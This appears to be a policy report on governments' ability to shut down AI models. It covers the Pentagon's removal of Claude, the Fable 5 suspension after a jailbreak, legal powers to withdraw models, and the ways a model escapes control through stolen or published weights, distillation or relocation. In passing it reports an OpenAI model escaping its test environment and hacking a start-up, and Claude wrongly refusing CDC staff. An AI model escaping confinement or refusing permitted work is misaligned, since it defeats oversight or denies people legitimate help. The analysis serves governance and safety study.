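| 10 September | Emil Michael, Pentagon | About 90% of the work has moved; Maven switched months ago; the rest will move by the end of the month |
| October | Former officials and contractors, to the BBC | The military used Claude until late September, including for operations against Iran; it was still in Maven more than a month after the deadline |
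| 5 October | A Pentagon official | The department has stopped using Anthropic's products |
| 11 October | Shyam Sankar, Palantir | The Pentagon has already replaced Claude, with no operational impact |

Michael and the BBC's sources disagree about Maven, the most important system. Both could be partly right, because Sankar said that people who build applications on the software choose which models to use. Palantir may therefore have installed the substitutes months earlier while some users stayed with Claude. But one account could also be wrong. Michael had a reason to make the change look quick, while most of the BBC's sources were anonymous and some no longer worked for the department. Anthropic could not settle the question because it cannot see how the department uses its models. It is also unclear whether the statement of 5 October covered the NSA's use of Mythos.

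Sankar's claim that the change did no harm also calls for some caution, because Palantir sells customers the ability to switch between models, and he credited that ability with driving its commercial growth. Michael was just as positive, telling reporters that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. One official, however, told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on features missing from GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI platform, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox. That complaint is about how the Pentagon installs AI, which a better model alone would not fix.

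### Who could turn the model off

In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions.

Anthropic replied that it could not do what he feared. In a filing to the appeals court, described in Axios' *Anthropic*, it said it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this evidence unrebutted. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. After that, Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down or read what users type. To update it, Anthropic must supply a new model, which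 goes through the same tests. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

The government then largely dropped the claim about remote access and argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivering it. This is harder to rule out, because training can make a model refuse a request without anyone intervening later. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude had accidentally refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Testing before deployment might catch such refusals, but it cannot cover every situation that arises in a war.

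The courts reached opposite conclusions about the risk. On 27 August, the day the six months ran out, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also ruled that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

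The appeals court in Washington counted that opacity in the government's favour. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that an unpredictable model from a supplier the department did not trust might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November.

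Both rulings can stand because they concern designations under different laws. Neither would have kept Claude in use at the Pentagon, since the lawsuits were about the penalties that came with the department's decision to stop using it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its own contractors, and Judge Lin agreed.

The Pentagon insisted that no outsider should be able to stop a model its forces were using, and Anthropic defended itself by showing that it could not. For shutdown orders, this agreement may matter more than the rulings. Military users have good reason not to want a remote off switch, because an enemy who broke into the supplier's systems might be able to use it. But without one, an order addressed to the developer would end the commercial service and leave the classified copies running. Only the department, or someone with authority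 over it, could stop those.

Sankar's list of replacements includes Nvidia's Nemotron, an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw once the Pentagon has a copy. But Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department now wanted several. A government with several models installed can give up any one of them more easily, so q rises when the government itself wants the shutdown. It may not rise when a court or legislature wants it and the department resists.

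### Dependence or slow installation

A pessimist could take the case as evidence that a military will not give up a useful model on time. The President and the defence secretary issued the order themselves and defended it in public, yet the Pentagon used Claude in combat within hours, one of its agencies adopted Mythos in April, and the department announced the end of its use of Claude about five weeks after its own deadline. Genbeta notes that nobody has explained the overrun.

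The dates also fit a less worrying explanation, that the Pentagon spent most of the seven months installing substitutes. Scientific American reported that, within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Yet the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI's models in June, and ChatGPT and Grok had only recently reached GenAI.mil by September. Getting a new supplier's models into working systems within months was fast by the department's usual standards, since Anthropic's own Top Secret clearance had taken 18 months of vetting.

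The disagreement about Maven bears on why the switch took so long. If Maven users had working substitutes for months and still ran Claude in late September, part of the delay was preference, and a firmer deadline might have shortened it. If Michael is right, the department left Claude roughly as fast as it could install something else. The time needed to install replacements probably explains most of the delay, since 90% of the work had moved by 10 September and the rest followed within a month. This also fits the NSA's behaviour. Several companies could replace Claude as an analyst's tool, but few if any could match what Mythos offered in April, and the ban did not hold for Mythos.

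The case is less informative about how quickly officials would stop using a dangerous model, because the dispute was about contract terms. Nobody in the Pentagon had to fear what Claude might do during the phase-out, and on 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael still wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials who believed a model was working against them might have accepted the loss of capability and removed it much faster.

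This removal was also easier than a safety shutdown might be because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and rival models could do the work without raising the same objection. If researchers found a fault common to all the leading models, the Pentagon would have nothing to switch to. If Claude had carried the 0.5% monthly risk of disaster from the earlier example, seven more months of use would have meant a 3.4% chance of disaster.

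## Legal powers to stop a model, and the June 2026 suspension

When the Pentagon removed Claude, it gave up its own use of the model. To stop a developer from serving everyone else, a government needs legal power over the developer. The European Union and the United States each have such a power, but both exempt their own security services from it. The United States also has a law that lets the government force companies to supply it.

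| Legal power | Who holds it | What it does | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Takes a model off the EU market | Use outside the EU, and purely military or national security use |
| Export-control letter | US Commerce Department | Bars foreigners from a model unless the developer gets a licence | Use by Americans, permanent residents and US agencies |
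| Defense Production Act, Title I | US President | Makes a company accept and fill government orders | Whatever the government orders the company to supply |

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request milder steps, such as measures to reduce risk when an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk to the EU. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

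This power has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's FAQ entry *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" officials' first choice and says that these talks will change little. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) likewise expects the Commission's AI Office to use its formal powers only where talks do not resolve its concerns.

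A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Three per cent of turnover is about eleven days' revenue. A developer that earned a tenth of its revenue in the EU would lose more by withdrawing its model for a year than by paying the maximum fine once, so the Commission might have to fine it repeatedly. Christoph also warns that the AI Office has too few staff, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

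Even full compliance would only withdraw the model from one market, which is the second degree of shutdown. Article 2(3) of the Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model that the French army also ran on its own servers, the company would have to stop selling it to the public, but the Act would not require the army to stop using it.

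### Export-control letters

The United States has no statute written for withdrawing a dangerous model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI that explicitly barred mandatory government licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

The Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad. They also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that these letters take effect at once, without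 the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

It is doubtful whether such a letter can apply to people who only use a model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that giving a foreigner the weights probably counts as releasing the technology. But a customer who sends a question and receives an answer doesn't see the weights, the architecture or the code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

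The government could reply that a foreign company can copy part of a model's ability through distillation, by training its own model on that model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work backwards, slowly and with difficulty, from a program's runnable version to something like the original source code, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as a deemed export.

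Rozenshtein finds the legal case more plausible, because the regulations also cover information needed to develop controlled items. Some of a model's answers might count as such information if they helped somebody build tools for cyberattacks. But he points out that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over a network, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access.

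The June letter was also weak because one of the provisions the department cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners from every country, including allies. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

A developer resisting a future letter could raise all these objections in court. Even if the developer lost, the letter would bar only foreigners, so a developer that could check its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans and the US government.

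In July an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked a start-up. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded by proposing a more direct power in the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the bill would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency order leading developers to install the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems.

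### A power to compel supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the government regularly uses Title I of the Act to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Title I also lets the President control the distribution of materials and services, and compel a company to accept a contract, but these more drastic powers are largely untested.

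The Act could undermine a shutdown if a developer wanted to withdraw a model that the military relied on, and the President ordered it to keep supplying the model. The outcome might depend on whether the developer still supplied the model to anyone, because the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer that had withdrawn the model from every customer would have a better case for refusing than one that was still selling it to banks.

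The government's position would be weaker if it also wanted changes to the model. Rozenshtein thinks an order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would look much more like a demand for a new product and might raise free speech objections. But refusing an order carries criminal penalties, so he expects a company would comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. The model would keep running in the meantime.

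The President must already find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April.

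Most of the Act's powers are close to expiring. They were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding bill extended them to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

### How the suspension began

Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

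Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Using the jailbreak, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a well-known figure had separately claimed on X on 10 June to have defeated Fable's safeguards.

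The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, and made no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Rozenshtein, this took a few hours.

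The US government stopped a closed model worldwide in an evening by writing to one company. This worked because, as Reddie notes, the weights of such models typically stay in the United States and only access to them crosses borders.

This was an easy test of a shutdown, however, because Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with and nobody had to find a copy abroad. The company also kept the weights and evidently went on working with the model, since it spent the following weeks building and testing a better safeguard for it. It had good reason to settle quickly. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks earlier and that its latest valuation was above $900 billion.

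### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly set out the government's position. He said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls after it refused. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

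The order may also have stemmed from intelligence that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report cited by Parameter. If so, fixing Fable's safeguards would have addressed only part of the government's concern.

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

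Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If these results are right, the suspension did little to reduce the danger officials had cited, because attackers could have used other models, including Chinese ones that a letter to Anthropic could not affect.

The company was assessing its own product, but it reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the changes. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

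### How the government lifted the controls

Anthropic and the government negotiated for two weeks. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei took little direct part. According to Wingrove and Metz's sources, that helped reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained under control, and the public could not use it for the next four days.

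The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to:

- give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security;
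- notify the government of significant jailbreaks and misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research.

It is unclear which of these commitments the government demanded and which Anthropic volunteered. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The cabinet secretary was describing the release as government-approved less than a month after an executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing.

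The suspension may have influenced other developers. In late June, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, with a wider release to follow. The administration had asked for this restriction, and the request alone may have been enough. But OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused, which probably made the request harder to turn down.

### Which US agencies kept access

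Anthropic's suspension also cut off some American officials, although export law did not require them to stop using either model. In Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), one anonymous source said that some NSA analysts were losing access, and another said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had also lost access to Mythos. Their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

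The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it did not affect Mythos Preview, the version from April. This could explain the claim in the headline of IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* that 200 firms quietly kept access to the company's cyber AI. CAISI probably had some access to Fable 5 during the suspension, since it tested the new safeguards. According to Reddie, the 26 June exemption covered major American companies and government agencies, so officials were among the first users to regain access.

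The NSA apparently used Mythos 5 through a service that Anthropic could switch off, unlike the Pentagon's classified copies of Claude. Its use of the model ended that way, rather than through a decision by officials who had weighed the danger. The q in the earlier formula was therefore high in June largely because of where the model was running. A government that expected another suspension could protect itself by asking for its own copy.

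### Reactions abroad

Foreign customers lost both models without warning. Project Glasswing had by then grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and some of these organisations ran critical infrastructure. Two days after the order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that such a situation could result from relying too much on certain models, and that it was never a good idea to have only one option.

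*What happens if America shuts off your AI?*, an opinion article in The New World, collects responses from Britain and France. Al Carns, a Labour MP, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. The French politician Gabriel Attal compared Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran can close to shipping. The article adds that Britain's AI Security Institute had no access to Mythos, although the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's release.

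In early June, before the suspension, the EU launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative to reduce its dependence on American technology. The suspension gave supporters of such plans a concrete example.

None of these politicians gave figures for customers moving to domestic or open-weight models. A large immediate shift would have been surprising, because the suspension lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised affected companies to find and then disable or reroute every tool that called the suspended models. Many could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. Showing a lasting shift would require evidence from later contracts and comparisons of use before and after June.

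Axios quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, who expected some customers to find Chinese models, especially open-source ones, an attractive back-up. He thought no other country was close enough to the United States in building data centres or making chips to worry the administration. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, similarly saw little prospect of competing with the large American models.

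### The incentive to build models beyond another state's reach

When a state switches off a model that foreigners use, it gives them a reason to prefer models it cannot switch off. Their response depends on how likely they think another suspension is.

Suppose a foreign ministry can use a closed American model or a weaker open-weight one that it runs itself. The American model is worth 20 more each year, but a sudden suspension would cost the ministry 100. For 5 a year, it could keep the open-weight model installed as a standby, which would cut the cost of a suspension to 25. If s is the chance of a suspension in a given year, the advantage over relying on the open-weight model alone is:

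American model alone = 20 − 100s

American model with standby = 15 − 25s

On these invented figures, the ministry does best to rely on the American model alone if s is below about 7%, add the standby if s is between 7% and 60%, and give up the American model only if s is above 60%. If the events of June raised its estimate of s from 2% to 15%, it would add the standby but keep its American supplier, which would fit Leicht's expectation.

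Back-ups could make some later shutdowns easier, because a government with a substitute has less reason to object or to shelter a copy. But the back-up runs on the ministry's own hardware, so an order from Washington could not stop it if it turned out to be dangerous. By then, the ministry might also depend on it.

Better enforcement could strengthen the incentive to leave. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which of their users were foreign nationals, in case other models came under similar controls. If developers build reliable nationality checks, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans kept the model. A suspension would then harm American companies and voters less, so Washington might order one more readily, which would raise s for everyone else.

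The reason for an order also matters. A foreign government has little to fear from a suspension it would have wanted itself, so only the risk of an order it considers unjustified should drive it away. Published evidence and clear rules would help it tell the two apart. In June the Commerce Department acted through a confidential letter that gave no details of the danger, so Carney's government, like Anthropic, had to guess at the case against the model.

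## How a model gets beyond the reach of a shutdown order

The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 everywhere in one evening because customers reached the model through services that Anthropic could switch off. A government loses this control if someone abroad already has a copy, the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, a rival trains its own model on the original's answers, or the company moves abroad. These routes differ in what leaves the country and who could prevent it.

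### Copies already abroad

A closed model's weights can be abroad with its developer's consent. Cloud companies run models in data centres close to their customers, partly because some customers want their data to stay in the region. Each of those data centres needs a copy of the weights. Amazon, for example, has offered Claude from Frankfurt and Tokyo. A foreign government could also buy its own copy for classified work, on terms like the Pentagon's.

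*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The estimate is based on planned data centres because better figures were not available. It measures computing power rather than the number of copies of a model, so even if it is right, a company with 95% of its chips in the United States may still have put the weights in a dozen other countries.

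These copies are easy to find because the developer and the cloud companies know where they put them. If an American company runs the servers, the US government can order it to delete the weights in Frankfurt as easily as in Virginia. The German government could prevent that only by intervening openly, for example by seizing the servers. But if a foreign ministry keeps a copy on its own isolated network, only the ministry can delete it. A developer could encrypt the weights and withhold the key after a shutdown, but a ministry might object, as the Pentagon did, to letting an outsider stop a model it relies on.

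The home state has the most control before a copy of the model leaves the country. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

Each additional holder of a model's weights is another possible source of a leak. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

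### Published weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Soon afterwards, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, Taiwan and Australia barred its products from government devices, and South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of its app for about two months.

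These measures dealt with the app, which sent users' data to China, but did little to restrict the model. Before the end of January, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 from their own data centres. In February the American search company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors suppress. Microsoft's president told the US Senate in May that the company did not let its staff use DeepSeek's app, although it sold access to the model. The two policies were consistent, because a copy on Microsoft's servers sends nothing to China. But a regulator worried about R1's abilities would have gained very little by blocking DeepSeek.

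A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Runway, an American company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that a dataset used to train it contained images of child sexual abuse. Runway removed the model in August 2024 without explanation. Other users then re-uploaded it there, on a page labeled as a mirror with no connection to Runway. Hugging Face could delete the mirror, but it could not delete the copies people have on their own disks.

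The chance that every holder of a model obeys an order to delete it falls quickly as the number of holders grows. If ten organisations abroad hold a closed model, and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, the value of h in the earlier example. If 1,000 people hold an open-weight model, and each is 99% likely to obey, again independently, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 23,000.

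An order can still reduce the use of an open-weight model. Cloud companies and sharing sites are few and visible, and most people would not take the trouble to run a model themselves. Removing the model from those services may therefore prevent most of the harm, unless one determined user is enough to cause it. In that case the only decision that matters is whether to publish, and developers often make it with little evidence. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for testing such models and reviewed 37 families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

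### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets the same file that a developer would publish, but need not tell anyone. The five security levels mentioned earlier come from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company, they identified 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states.

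*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly the third level, enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and disloyal employees but not states. This is an outside estimate, but it fits the companies' own aims. The security standard Anthropic adopted for its stronger models in 2025 expressly excluded attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company and by a few other groups with comparable resources. States are therefore the attackers most likely to succeed, and they also have the hardware to run the models they steal and little reason to return them.

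In April 2026 outsiders gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, though there are no reports that they took its weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) described a handful of people in a private online forum who got access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release and had used it regularly. The Next Web reported that they came in through a supplier's systems, apparently with help from someone at a contractor. Anthropic had no evidence that they had reached its core systems.

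Unauthorised users of this kind rely on servers they don't control, so Anthropic or its supplier can cut them off, and a shutdown would also end their access. A thief who has the weights can keep running the model after either step. The Mythos case is still discouraging about detection, because Bloomberg's report came two weeks after the announcement on 7 April. It also suggests that a developer's own security level overstates how well the model is protected if its suppliers are easier to break into.

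An employee could also steal a model. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Those files concerned chips and data-centre software, but someone who can take design documents unnoticed might also be able to take model weights.

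The developer is best placed to prevent the theft of a model. Neither it nor its government can reverse a theft, because arresting the thief does not delete the copies. The chance of detecting a theft afterwards depends on what the thief does with the model. Redwood Research points out that a highly capable model would look suspicious if it appeared without a long training run. That would expose a company that sold access to a stolen model, but an intelligence agency that used one in secret might never be detected.

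A shutdown can weaken security, because a developer has less reason to pay for guarding a model's weights once the model earns nothing. An order that stops all use but lets the developer keep the weights should therefore specify how well the developer must protect them.

### Distilled models

Through distillation, a foreign company can train its own model on another model's answers without the weights crossing the border. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse them of using millions of exchanges with American models to train their own since at least late 2024, and consider this the core of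 the companies' strategy. They think China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice without directing it.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day, but spent more effort defending distillation than denying it. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation.

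The ministry has a point about the law, because distillation is not illegal, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it through their terms of service, which are hard to enforce against a company in China. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. For now, prevention is mostly up to the developers.

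Developers do notice when others collect their models' answers. Lawfare reports that Anthropic traced 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to Chinese laboratories. But by the time a developer closes an account, its user already has the answers. Reuters describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them in training material for a Chinese model. Such material remains useful after the original model has been shut down.

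Fable 5 may be an example. The advisory lists it among 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, and CyberScoop dates a similar White House accusation to June. The public could use Fable 5 for only three days that month before the suspension. If the accusation and its date are right, Moonshot had probably collected its material before the Commerce Department acted.

A distilled model is a partial copy. It learns to imitate the original on the kinds of question its developer chose to ask, so it can pick up selected skills but not the original's full range. A model with a hidden flaw in its aims might not pass that flaw on. But if the original was shut down for one dangerous skill, such as writing attacks on software, a rival that had gathered answers about that skill might have all it needed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also warned that distilled models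 can lose the original's safeguards, according to RTTNews.

A shutdown cuts off the supply of new answers for distillation. Kratsios argued in April that companies that build on distillation may fall behind as American developers get better at preventing it. How far behind is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. If they are right, a Chinese model might reach the same dangerous skill without any distillation, and a US shutdown would only delay it.

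An order that named Fable 5 would not cover Moonshot's Kimi K3, even if Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on Fable's answers. The models have different owners and weights, and comparing the files would not reveal a connection. A government could extend the order to every model trained on Fable's answers, but it would then have to prove how each suspect model was trained. Such an order would also affect many developers who had done nothing unusual, since AI companies commonly distil one another's models and much of the text on the internet now comes from AI.

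The alternative is to ban any model that shows the dangerous skill in a test, whatever its origin. This would cover distilled copies without a dispute over which model they came from. It would also cover unrelated models, making it a rule for the whole industry, and other countries would have to adopt it before it could affect Moonshot.

### A company that moves away

A developer that expected a shutdown could try to leave the country first. Redwood Research argues that a leading American company could not do so. To escape American power completely, it would have to take its chips, staff, money and weights with it, because anything left with an American supplier would give the government leverage over it.

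The President could block all of these except the staff. Moving AI chips abroad counts as an export even if nobody sells them, so the Commerce Department could refuse a licence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Neither step needs a vote in Congress. The company could not leave in secret either, because smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time and a leading developer would need to move millions.

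The company could abandon its chips and start again elsewhere, but Redwood Research expects it would lose its competitive position. Chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply the company. Almost every large international bank does business in the United States and would have to turn the company away, so it would struggle even to pay salaries.

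The legality of the freeze is in some doubt. IEEPA does not let the President restrict exports of "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied partly on that exception when they blocked orders against TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are informational materials. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against Trump's IEEPA tariffs seems less relevant because, as Redwood Research notes, tariffs are taxes, whereas a freeze is an outright restriction.

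A larger gap is that the argument concerns a company that wants to stay at the frontier. Someone who only wants to keep one finished model running needs the weights and some servers, not millions of chips. A typical batch of smuggled chips would be more than enough. Redwood Research answers that moving the weights would be a crime, that the government would probably detect it, and that the company's leaders could go to prison. This should deter executives with families and fortunes in the United States, but it would be less of a deterrent to the founders of a small company who never meant to return.

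Small companies are harder to keep in the country in other ways. They often rent computing power instead of owning it, so they have no chips to export, and a dozen people can emigrate without attracting attention. Their models will usually be less capable than the leading ones, but a model trained for one dangerous task may not need to be large.

Other home states would also find it harder to stop a company leaving. If a French developer decided to move to the Gulf, France could prosecute its managers and freeze their assets in France, but it could not by itself cut the company off from Nvidia's chips or the world's banks. The United States could, and Redwood Research cites its use of sanctions to make European companies obey US restrictions on Iran. Another home state could therefore cut off chips and banking only if the United States agreed with the shutdown.

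China has instead exerted pressure through a company's founders. Butterfly Effect, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, made Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research for its users. In the summer of 2025 the company moved to Singapore, laid off its staff in China and removed its Chinese web presence, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it in late December for around $2 billion. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) dates the first official sign of a Chinese review to 8 January. On 27 April China's main planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement.

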